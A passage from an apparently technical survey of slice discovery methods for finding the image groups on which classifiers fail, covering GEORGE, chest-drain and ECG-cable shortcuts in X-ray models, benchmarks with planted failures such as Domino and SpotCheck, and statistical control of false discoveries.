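
where n_g is the number of images in the group. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it multiplies the weight of the sampled group by e^(ηL), where L is that group's current loss and η is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. A group with a persistently high loss therefore gains influence until its loss falls.

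*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that this fails in large networks without further precautions. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves the algorithm little to correct. The network still does badly on new examples from some groups. When a strong penalty on large weights or an early end to training kept the network from fitting so closely, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

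GEORGE retrains a classifier on its clusters in this way. On Waterbirds, the penalty on large weights was 10,000 times as strong as in ordinary training. The table shows performance on the worst subclass, taken from the paper's 2022 revision. Figures are percent accuracy, except for ISIC, which uses AUC. The Waterbirds figure for true labels is an estimate based on the paper's average results.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE's clusters | True subclass labels |
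|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | about 91 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| Undersampled MNIST | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| ISIC, lesions without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

GEORGE reduced the error on the worst subclass by 22% on average. On Waterbirds, the error fell from 36.7% to 23.8%, a 35% reduction. The average is 22% when the ISIC result is taken from the biopsied lesions, and 19% when it is taken from the lesions without a patch. With true subclass labels, the average reduction was 51%.

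The other figure, "up to 22" percentage points, is a gain in accuracy on Waterbirds alone, from 60.7% to 83.3%. It comes from a separate experiment that changed how the researchers chose which saved version of each network to keep. They based the choice on validation images in which birds on the unusual background counted for more than in training.

This choice alone has a large effect. When the researchers kept the version with the best true accuracy on the worst subclass, ordinary training reached 68.8% and GEORGE reached 83.8%. A gap of about 15 points therefore remained when both methods used this ideal rule.

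#### What a gain shows

The same kind of network did better on the same Waterbirds images after a change in training, which is evidence that inherent difficulty does not explain all the errors. The improvement does not show which property caused the errors, however. Most of the images in GEORGE's cluster for water birds on land showed water birds on water, so the retraining did not test the effect of the background by itself.

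Group DRO also came with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which could have changed the result on its own. The researchers therefore ran group DRO with the original classes as groups, and again with random groups of the same sizes as the true subclasses. GEORGE generally did better than these controls, but it compared poorly with them on CelebA. The gain of 13.4 points on blond men is therefore not good evidence that the clusters had identified the right group.

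#### What the lack of a gain shows

GEORGE fell far short of fixing the failure on CelebA and achieved almost nothing on ISIC. On CelebA, retraining with the true subclass labels fixed most of the failure, so the problem was the clusters. On ISIC, even retraining with the true labels brought no real gain. Group DRO with labels for the colored patch did not significantly reduce the training loss on lesions without a patch, although it is designed to reduce that loss.

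Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify, perhaps because the network lacks capacity. Retraining alone cannot distinguish this cause from unclear images or wrong labels. A developer with only the clusters could not even tell the CelebA case from the ISIC case. Labeling the suspected subclass by hand and retraining with those labels would help tell the two cases apart.

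Retraining with poor groups can also reduce accuracy on the worst subclass. On undersampled MNIST, that accuracy was 93.9% with ordinary training, 96.3% with five clusters per class, and 90.8% with 100 clusters per class.

Mislabeled images are a particular danger because group DRO gives the most weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The researchers tested this by giving a fixed share of the images in each subclass the wrong class label. With a rule that discarded small clusters, GEORGE still beat ordinary training by 3 points on MNIST and by 0.04 in AUC on ISIC, as long as the wrong labels in each class were fewer than the images in its smallest subclass. With more wrong labels than that, a group of mislabeled images becomes hard to distinguish from a real rare subclass.

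### Comparing images with and without the cue

To test a cue, a developer can compare images that have it with images that lack it, while keeping other relevant properties the same. Rudolph and colleagues did this for chest tubes by measuring the AUC separately for large and small collapses.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used slices to look for such a cue that could explain why chest X-ray classifiers perform differently on men and women. Earlier work had found gaps for several diseases, even when the training set contained equal numbers of each, and a later study had ruled out breast shadows as the reason. Olesen and colleagues examined the gaps for collapsed lung and for atelectasis, in which part of a lung fails to inflate fully, using the CXR14 and CheXpert collections.

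They trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of men and women, with one image per patient. They then added a small layer to reduce its features to 128 dimensions, and trained this layer on the same diagnosis so that it would tend to keep information relevant to the prediction. They fitted Gaussian mixtures separately to patients with and without the disease, and ranked the clusters by their Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't. A lower score is better.

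#### Drains and the gap between men and women

For collapsed lung, the best and worst slices contained different shares of patients with drains. The paper describes the worst slice of healthy patients as having unusually few drains and the worst slice of patients with a collapse as having unusually many. A classifier that relied on drains would produce the reverse. The description may be a wording error, because the classifier was more confident of a collapse when there was a drain. This was true for men and women, with and without a collapse, in both collections with drain labels. This comparison is better evidence than the slices because it holds sex and diagnosis fixed.

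A drain can create a gap between men and women only if it is more common in one of the groups. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Among patients with a collapse, the shares were almost equal, at 50.5% and 50.2%. A classifier that detected only drains would have an AUC of

½ × (1 + share of drains with a collapse − share of drains without one),

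which is 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. The different drain rates could thus produce a gap of 0.04 without any difference in how collapsed lungs look in men and women. In a real classifier that also uses other evidence, the effect would probably be smaller.

Olesen and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the CheXpert test set. The AUC differed significantly between men and women with the natural drain rates (p < 0.001), but not when they made the rates equal (p > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains caused a large part of the gap.

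This is fairly strong support, because the test changed the suspected cause and the gap changed too. But a nonsignificant difference may not be zero, and the p-values come from only ten random splits of the data. The slices also differed in which other diseases the patients had, which the researchers did not investigate further. Many of the drain labels came from people without medical training, and the share of collapsed lungs with a drain in CXR14 was below 50%, well under the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported.

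Comparing the two collections is a more demanding test. Among CXR14 patients with a collapse, drains were more common in men than in women (49.5% against 42.8%). If drain rates were similar in patients without a collapse, the classifier should do better on men in CXR14, whereas in CheXpert it should do better on women. CXR14 had no drain labels for patients without a collapse, so the comparison is inconclusive.

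#### Monitor cables in atelectasis

For atelectasis, the researchers looked through the slices and noticed the cables of ECG machines, which monitor the heart. They labeled 100 images from each of four slices and found these shares with cables:

| Patients | Worst slice | Best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The classifier gives false alarms for healthy patients with cables and is less confident about sick patients without them, as we would expect if it treats cables as a sign of disease. The search also saved a lot of labeling, since 400 images were enough to reveal this pattern.

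The evidence for cables is much weaker than for drains. The researchers do not report a test with equal shares of cables, so the link to the gap between men and women remains a hypothesis. Patients with cables may also be more seriously ill or more often lying down, which changes how a chest X-ray looks. Comparing patients in the same position with and without cables would help separate these explanations.

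### Locating a confusion inside the network

The tests so far treat the network as a whole. GRAPHIC, a method from Fröhlich and colleagues, shows at which layers two classes are hard to tell apart. It trains a linear classifier, or probe, on the features at each of several layers, as Nguyen and Kornblith did for subclasses, and leaves the network unchanged.

The probe then classifies images it did not train on. GRAPHIC draws an arrow from each class s to each other class t, weighted by the share of images from s that the probe assigns to t. A standard algorithm groups classes that are confused with each other more than they would be in a random graph with the same totals.

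The probes can learn either the true labels or the network's own predictions. If they learn the true labels, their accuracy measures how well a linear rule can separate the classes at each layer. If they learn the network's predictions, it measures how well a linear rule can predict the network's final decisions, including its mistakes, from that layer's features.

At the second of four stages in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the probe often classified flatfish as men but did not classify men as flatfish. If the two classes looked alike, the probe would be more likely to confuse them in both directions. The one-sided pattern suggests that the flatfish images contain something typical of men, and many do show an angler holding up a catch. "Man" might even be a correct answer for these images by the standard Peychev and colleagues apply to ImageNet. In a dataset with classes of very different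 sizes, one-sided confusion could also arise because the network favors the larger class.

A confusion at an early layer does not have to cause an error, since later layers may still resolve it. A linear probe's failure also does not show that the information is missing, because later layers can use features in ways the probe cannot. In a vision transformer, linear separability at the early layers rose and then fell during training, while the later layers continued to improve.

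GRAPHIC compares labeled classes, so it cannot find an unlabeled subclass by itself. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the probes could learn other labeled concepts. For collapsed lungs, a developer could train probes to separate untreated patients from healthy ones. If the probes succeeded at a middle layer but failed at the last one, the middle layer would contain relevant information that was lost by the last layer. If they failed at every layer, the sign of collapse might be too subtle for the network to detect or missing from the image at that resolution.

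#### Changing the color of leaves

In the ResNet-50, maples and oaks were still easy to confuse at the last stage. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that the maples in CIFAR-100 often have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks are green. They tested the effect of leaf color by editing five images of each kind of tree.

Turning three autumn maples green changed the prediction from maple to oak in two cases and to willow in the third. Recoloring one of two green maples corrected the network's prediction from oak to maple. The network already classified the other correctly, and recoloring it raised the probability of maple only from 14.62% to 15.67%. Recoloring the oaks made maple more likely in all five images and changed the prediction to maple in two.

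All ten images moved in the expected direction, and six changed class. Such edits are more direct evidence than comparing different photographs, because the tree, background and lighting stay the same. But editing by hand can leave other traces, and the researchers report no control edit, such as recoloring the sky by a similar amount.

The result also doesn't show how many of the network's mistakes are due to leaf color. To measure that, a developer could recolor a random sample of misclassified maples and oaks and count how many the network then gets right. Making the same edit to correctly classified trees would show how many new mistakes the edit causes.

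## Tests against failures known in advance

A developer can test a suspected cause, such as leaf color, only after someone has found the failing group. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's failures, so it is hard to measure how often slice discovery methods find such groups. Suppose a method returns ten slices, and a developer recognizes one as the patients without a chest drain. The other nine could be false alarms or real failures that nobody had noticed. The developer also cannot tell how many failures the method missed, because finding out would require measuring accuracy on every describable kind of image in the collection, and there are far too many.

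To test a slice discovery method against known failures, researchers alter the training data so that a classifier fails on kinds of images they have chosen. They then run the method without giving it any information about the change and compare the slices it finds with the groups they chose.

### Scoring the slices

The simplest score is precision at 10. For each planted failure, it measures what share of the ten top-ranked images in the best-matching slice belong to that failure. This resembles what a person would see after looking at ten images, but it doesn't count the rest of the slice or any slices that match no planted failure.

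Plumb and colleagues use two stricter measures. A slice belongs to a planted failure if at least 80% of its images come from that failure. A method discovers the failure if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Several slices can count together because a person who saw one slice of zebras with people and another of zebras without people could work out that the classifier fails on zebras. Then

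discovery rate = planted failures discovered / all planted failures,

false discovery rate = slices that belong to no planted failure / all slices returned.

For example, suppose a classifier has three planted failures: A with 100 images, B with 50 and C with 40. A method returns five slices that do not overlap:

| Slice | From A | From B | From C | Other images | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
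| 1 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 3 | A (95%) |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 6 | A (85%) |
| 4 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2 | B (90%) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 27 | none |

Slices 1 and 3 together contain 91 of the 100 images in A, so the method has discovered A. Slice 4 belongs to B but contains only 18 of the 50 images in B, too few to count as a discovery. The discovery rate is 1/3 and the false discovery rate is 2/5. Slice 2 counts as a false discovery even though every image in it comes from a planted failure.

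These results depend heavily on the thresholds. If both were 50% instead of 80%, slice 2 would belong to B, the discovery rate would rise to 2/3, and the false discovery rate would fall to 1/5. Precision at 10 could be even higher, averaging 0.8 if the top ten images were all from A in slice 1 and all from B in slice 4, and four of the top ten in slice 2 were from C.

In practice, Plumb and colleagues count false discoveries slightly more leniently. They stop at the last slice the method needed to reach its discovery rate. In the example, that is slice 3, so the false discovery rate would be 1/3. They also leave out any classifier for which the method discovered nothing.

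### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on failures planted in real data. They first surveyed published failures and identified three common causes, then created each kind as follows:

- For a rare subclass, they selected training images so that the subclass made up between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a spurious cue, they selected images so that the label had a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.8 with some other attribute. The failing group consists of the images in which the two disagree, such as collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one.
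- For wrong labels, they gave each image in a subclass a wrong label with a probability of between 1% and 30%.

If 500 of 1,000 images have the label and 500 have the attribute, a correlation of 0.6 means that 400 of the 500 images with the label also have the attribute. The paper's formula for selecting the images uses the variance where it should use the standard deviation. This may only be a misprint, but if the code has the same error, an intended correlation of 0.6 would have been 0.15 in this example.

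The researchers trained a separate network on each altered dataset and kept the cases in which accuracy on the planted group was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. This left 1,235 cases: 984 with photographs from CelebA and ImageNet, 221 with chest X-rays, and 30 with recordings of brain activity. Spurious cues accounted for 706 of them, wrong labels for 327 and rare subclasses for 202.

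Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of the cases, and no earlier method did so in more than 23%. Rare subclasses were generally the hardest to find, probably because a search has few images of them to work with.

For spurious cues, a simple baseline that sorts images by their label and the classifier's prediction did better than Domino. It puts all the missed collapsed lungs in one slice and all the false alarms in another. If a classifier relies on drains, most of the collapses it misses have no drain, so the slice of missed collapses consists largely of the planted group. For rare subclasses and wrong labels in photographs, Domino had an average precision at 10 of 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method. Every method that needed features received the same external embedding, so the comparison does not show how well GEORGE or Spotlight would have done with the classifier's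 own features.

The 36% could be an underestimate, because a trained network may have failures besides the planted one, and finding those does not raise a method's score. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers by drawing their predictions at random. For photographs, a simulated classifier was right 40% of the time in the planted group and 75% of the time elsewhere, with no pattern to its other mistakes. The methods often scored higher on these classifiers. But the 35-point gap is also larger than many trained networks would have, so the higher scores do not show how often the methods had found unplanted failures in the trained networks.

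### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues tuned PlaneSpot on computer-generated pictures from SpotCheck, a benchmark they built so that they would know all of a classifier's failures. The classifier has to detect whether a picture contains a square. The picture may also contain a rectangle, a circle or text, and the objects can differ in size, color and texture. The background can be white or gray, and plain or speckled. In each dataset, six to eight of these features vary, each with two equally likely values.

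A planted failure is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a striped orange square and some text on a speckled background. A combination of five values occurs in roughly 1 in 32 pictures, and a combination of seven occurs in roughly 1 in 128. The researchers created 100 configurations, each with its own dataset, one to three planted failures and a ResNet-18. Every training picture that matched a planted failure had the wrong label, while all the test pictures had correct labels.

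The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted failures and almost always wrong inside them, so any other systematic error could only have been small. Each method used the setting that had done best on the 20 tuning networks, searched the test pictures that contained a square, and could return up to ten slices.

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% |
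| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points for the discovery rates and about 1 point for the false discovery rates. Barlow's low false discovery rate overstates how well Barlow performed, because the rate excludes the configurations in which Barlow found nothing.

When a network had more failures, all four methods discovered a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Most earlier evaluations planted only one failure per classifier, so they probably overstated how well the methods would work in practice. Missing a failure can do harm even if a developer fixes the others, because correcting one failure often made a classifier worse on another in research that Plumb and colleagues cite.

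Failures defined by more features are rarer, and every method except Spotlight was less likely to find them. All the methods also had more trouble when the definition included whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. The networks must have used the square's position when they misclassified these pictures, so their internal representations contained that information. PlaneSpot and Spotlight search those representations, but they still missed more of these failures than of others.

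Slices often combined several planted failures, like slice 2 in the example. Of the images in undiscovered failures, between 33% (Spotlight) and 57% (PlaneSpot) were in such mixed slices. A developer looking at a mixed slice would see real failures but might struggle to describe what they had in common. Spotlight was the only method that often failed to return these images at all, leaving out 13% of them. It looks only for regions of high loss, whereas the other methods divide up all the images.

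The choice of features also made a large difference. When Domino used the classifier's own features instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate rose from 64% to 80% and its false discovery rate fell from 7% to 2%. CLIP learned mainly from web images, which look little like these arrangements of shapes.

#### The same test on photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labeled 80 kinds of object. The networks had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. The researchers again used wrong labels to plant failures, which were either broad, such as zebras, or narrow, such as elephants with people. The wrong labels did not always produce the intended failures, so the results include only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the share of target objects the network detected was at least 20 percentage points lower in each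 planted group than elsewhere.

Networks trained on real photographs can have failures that the researchers didn't plant, so the false discovery rate can't be calculated. The researchers also lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% because the task was harder. In a smaller experiment on OpenImages, another collection of photographs, the networks had to tell birds from other animals, and each planted failure was one kind of bird. In that experiment, slices needed to contain only 30% of a failure's images to count as discovering it.

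| Method | Discovery rate, MS-COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 48% | 61% |
| Domino | 38% | 57% |
| Spotlight | 14% | 56% |
| Barlow | 9% | 39% |

Even with the lower thresholds, the best method found fewer than half of the planted failures in MS-COCO. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino is uncertain on both collections because each of their scores has a standard error of about 5 points.

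Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs, partly because CLIP's features suit them better. It also did better than PlaneSpot when a network had a single broad failure, but worse when it had several. A developer rarely knows beforehand which case applies.

The networks were less likely to learn narrow failures when the researchers planted several failures at once. Narrow failures made up 54% of those learned in configurations with one planted failure but 40% in those with three. To separate the effects of number and breadth, the researchers compared 82 configurations with only broad failures and 70 with only one failure each. Discovery rates generally fell as the number of failures rose and were lower for narrow failures than for broad ones, as in SpotCheck.

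### InfEmbed and CB-SLICE

Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on the 1,235 cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues created. The table gives the average precision at 10 for the two kinds of image.

| Images and cause of failure | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, rare subclass | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Photographs, spurious cue | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Photographs, wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 |
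| Chest X-rays, rare subclass | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays, spurious cue | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays, wrong labels | 0.58 | 0.73 |

InfEmbed's largest gain over Domino was on rare subclasses in photographs. These were the hardest kind of failure for Domino, but InfEmbed did worse on spurious cues than on rare subclasses, so the hardest kind depends partly on the method. On the recordings of brain activity, Domino scored higher than InfEmbed on wrong labels, 0.90 to 0.81.

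Wang and colleagues also recreated SpotCheck. InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (91% compared with 85%), but also about twice the false discovery rate (15% compared with 7%). The difference in discovery rate is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 9 points in InfEmbed's score. Their version had only four varying features, so its failures could not be as specific as most of those in the original. The scores they list for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those from the original test, which had six to eight varying features, so it would be unfair to compare InfEmbed with those three.

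The most recent of these comparisons, in *CB-SLICE* (2026), uses four datasets with known failing groups. Three are Waterbirds, CelebA (here with the person's sex as the label) and MNIST-Sum (the pairs of digits with a red tint on most pairs of 1s). The fourth is MetaShift, in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. All the methods searched for failures of the same concept bottleneck models, and the table shows precision at 10 for one of the two ways of training them.

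| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| k-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE is clearly ahead on CelebA and MNIST-Sum. On Waterbirds its lead over Domino is within the variation between training runs, and on MetaShift it is level with GEORGE.

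A second score measures what share of the whole matched slice, not just its top ten images, belongs to the known group. On Waterbirds this was 70% for CB-SLICE and 17% for Domino. Most of Domino's slice was therefore other birds, even though its top ten images mostly showed the failing group.

CB-SLICE had two advantages. Its concept labels included the planted cues, such as the background in Waterbirds and the red tint in MNIST-Sum. It also clusters only misclassified images, and the failing group makes up a much larger share of these than of all images. For example, if a group makes up 5% of a class, and the classifier is right on 60% of the group and 98% of the other images, the group accounts for about 51% of the mistakes. Even mistakes picked at random would then belong to the group about half the time. The comparison omits the baseline that sorts images by label and prediction, which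 would have shown how much of CB-SLICE's lead comes from clustering only mistakes.

Spotlight's results show how much a score can depend on the benchmark. It found 79% of the planted failures in SpotCheck, but its precision at 10 was never above 0.20 in this table. Domino, PlaneSpot, InfEmbed and CB-SLICE each came first in a comparison run by their own developers. The developers may have been better at setting up their own method than the others, so small differences in these tables are weak evidence that one method is better.

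### How planted failures differ from natural ones

Wrong labels are an unusual cause of failure. Few real datasets mislabel every image of one kind, and Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that failures created this way may differ from natural ones. They chose this approach because it was the only one that reliably produced the failures they wanted. In a separate trial with 50 configurations, they also tried weaker changes to the training data:

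| Change to the pictures in each planted failure | Configurations in which the network learned the failures |
|---|---|
| Half have wrong labels | 36 of 50 |
| 30% have wrong labels | 5 of 50 |
| None appear in training | 0 of 50 |

With MS-COCO, the networks learned only some of the planted failures, so the researchers no longer controlled how many failures each network had or how specific those failures were.

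The last row is surprising because it means that a network could recognize squares in a combination of features it had never seen. The pictures are so simple that the network could do this using what it had learned from other combinations. But in the dolphin experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, which used real photographs, removing only some of a subclass's training images lowered accuracy on that subclass. SpotCheck therefore cannot show how well a method finds failures caused by rarity, whereas Domino's benchmark includes such failures.

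The planted failures are also easier to find because they are severe, since a larger gap in accuracy guarantees a larger difference in the classifier's features. In SpotCheck the gap is almost 100 points, so some rule based on those features can distinguish the failing pictures from other pictures of squares almost perfectly. In the MS-COCO experiment the minimum gap is 20 points, which guarantees only that some rule can reach at least 60% accuracy on equal numbers of images from the two groups. SpotCheck therefore especially favors methods that search the classifier's own features, which may partly explain why Domino improved when it used them.

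With only one planted failure, a developer might hardly need a clustering method. A failure defined by five features, the square and four others, covers about one in 16 of the pictures with squares. The network gets nearly all of these wrong and about 1% of the others, so the planted failure makes up about 87% of all the mistakes, and returning every misclassified picture would count as discovering it. With seven features, the share falls to about 61%. With several failures, the method also has to separate the mistakes that belong to different failures. This helps explain why adding features and adding failures both made the task harder.

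SpotCheck also requires any two failures to have different values for at least two of the same features. Otherwise, the same errors could be divided into failures in more than one way, and it would be unclear which slices are correct. Suppose a network fails on all pictures with circles and on gray pictures without circles. The same pictures can be described as all gray pictures and white pictures with circles. If the four combinations of color and circle are equally common, a method that returned the second description would have a discovery rate of zero against the first.

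Natural failures have no such rule. Plumb and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier for baseball gloves had low confidence on photographs of people with gloves away from a baseball field. On their two-dimensional map, confidence fell gradually toward this group and was already reduced on neighboring photographs, nearly all of which showed baseball fields. Any boundary around such a failure is partly arbitrary, and a method's precision and discovery rate would depend on where the researchers drew it.

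## Checking a suspected failure with people and fresh images

A slice discovery method looks for errors, so the error rate inside a slice usually overstates the problem. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, the slice contained only the 10% of photographs that the classifier got wrong.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis requires images that match its description, including those the classifier gets right.

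### The worst of 20 clusters

Chance distorts error rates too, even if an algorithm forms its clusters without using the errors. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of every kind of image, and the algorithm divides 1,000 images into 20 clusters of 50. The standard deviation of the accuracy in one cluster is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042,

or 4.2 percentage points. A developer will look first at the worst of the 20 clusters, which is typically about 1.9 standard deviations below the average. Its accuracy will be about 82%, with nine errors instead of the expected five, although the classifier has no weakness there. On 50 new images of the same kind, the expected accuracy is 90% again.

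Accuracy varies more in small clusters, a danger that *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) also points out. With 20 images per cluster, the worst of 20 clusters would have an accuracy of about 76% on average.

*FreaAI* (2021) tests whether a slice is worse than a random group of the same size. If the classifier is right on K of N examples overall and on k of the n examples in the slice, the probability that a random group does at least as badly is

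p = Σ C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n), for x from 0 to k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In an example with credit records, a model was right on 230 of 300 records (77%) but on only 14 of the 21 in one slice (67%). The formula gives p = 0.19, so almost one random group in five would do as badly. The formula also assumes that nobody chose the slice for its errors. For the worst slice of many, p comes out too small.

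### Testing a description on new images

The remedy is to write the description down first and then measure accuracy on matching images that were not used in the search. These images have to be chosen by whether they fit the description, not by how close they are to the slice in feature space.

Even with new images, a false description can pass by luck if a developer tests many of them, as *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) warns. If 25 descriptions are tested independently, none describes a real failure, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

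The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of descriptions. Suppose accuracy on the whole class is 90% and the developer finds 50 new images for each description. A single description would need ten errors (80% accuracy) to pass the test, but each of 20 descriptions would need 13 (74% accuracy).

This rule guards against even one false result, which can be too strict for a search that people will follow up anyway. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false results among those that pass. It sorts the m values of p from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

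p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα / m,

and accepts the first k descriptions. With α = 0.1, on average no more than 10% of the accepted descriptions should be false.

Descriptions often overlap, as "dark photographs" and "photographs taken indoors" do, and the standard guarantee does not cover every kind of overlap. *SubROC* (2025) uses a stricter procedure that does. For m groups, it divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for 20 groups. *SubROC* searches for groups in one part of the data and tests them on the other. For each group, it draws 1,000 random subsets with the same size and class balance to see how often they are as unusual as the group.

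With enough images, even a gap of one percentage point can pass such a test. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance the developer chooses beforehand. In one of its analyses, about 90% of the flagged groups are expected to have a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above the average.

#### The cost of skipping the correction

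In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested searches without such safeguards. They had language models look for patterns in the behavior of other models that generate text or images, and between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by the uncorrected searches were false. The figures may differ for image classifiers, but several slice discovery methods also use a language model to propose descriptions.

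The researchers then used half of their queries for the search and half for testing, correcting for the number of patterns. The share of false patterns fell to around their 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

Their tests use e-values, which suit a developer who collects images in batches. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real failure, so a large value is evidence of one. One way to calculate it from p is

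E = κp^(κ − 1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. The developer can multiply the e-values from successive batches of new images. With κ = 0.5 and p = 0.001, one batch gives E = 15.8, and a second batch with the same result raises the product to 250. For 20 descriptions and a limit of 10% false results, a single description passes if its e-value is at least 20/0.1 = 200. One batch would therefore not be enough, but two would. The guarantee holds however much the descriptions overlap.

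### What people conclude from slices

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at slices form correct hypotheses about where a model fails. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in MS-COCO photographs, without planting any failures. For each of five classes (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices each from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline of randomly chosen mistakes, 60 in total.

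The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each described 12 slices, and three people described each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images, with the model's mistakes marked in red. They wrote one description that fitted as many images as possible, marked the images it fitted, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. They did not know which method had produced the slice.

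To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched it, without knowing which method had produced the hypothesis or how the model had performed on the photographs. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to the phrase "a photo of" followed by the class name.

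They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. Seventy of these (51%) were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes, with standard errors of 7 to 8 points. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant.

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were still wrong by this standard. People also sometimes spotted a real weakness by looking at random mistakes, so a slice discovery method is useful only to the extent that it improves on that.

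#### Coherent slices can mislead

Participants found the Domino and PlaneSpot slices easier to describe than random mistakes, and their descriptions fitted more of the images, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9. In this study, however, the number of images a description fitted did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct (the correlation was 0.06). Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods.

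The sample was too small to rule out a modest correlation, but the zebra example shows why a strong one is unlikely.

#### Different people see different patterns

All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one slice, all three wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

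Two annotators compared the descriptions, and the researchers counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator thought it was. A stricter rule would have produced even less agreement. Different descriptions can both be right, since a slice can contain two real failures, but one person's description of a slice is not enough.

### How the choice of test images changes the answer

Johnson and colleagues repeated their check, choosing photographs in two other ways. First, they compared the matching photographs with the whole class instead of the 100 most typical photographs. Second, they made the same comparison but ranked photographs by how much better they fitted the full description than the class name alone. For "a giraffe with zebras", this favors photographs that contain zebras over those that just show a very clear giraffe. The table gives the share of hypotheses that were correct.

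| Slices | Main check | Compared with the whole class | Different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The methods stayed in the same order, but the overall share of correct hypotheses ranged from 37% to 68%. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest, and these are often easy for the model. On broccoli, the model correctly classified 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest but only 58% of the whole class. The study is therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often people are right.

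The comparison may also favor Domino, because it forms its slices in CLIP's feature space and the researchers used CLIP to find the test photographs. These photographs came from the same part of MS-COCO that the methods had searched. Some could therefore have been in the slices, which would make hypotheses look more accurate than they were.

Many of the 44 hypotheses that the researchers could not check were probably about rare kinds of image, which matter most in medicine. The study covers one model, five kinds of everyday object and 15 students. Doctors looking at X-rays might recognize patterns that students would miss, or agree with each other more often.

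### Descriptions tested on photographs from the web

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran Domino on ImageNet classifiers for six objects, including bananas, brooms and lemons, and kept five of its captions per object. For each caption that made sense, they collected the first 50 images that fitted it from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, and measured how often the classifier failed on them.

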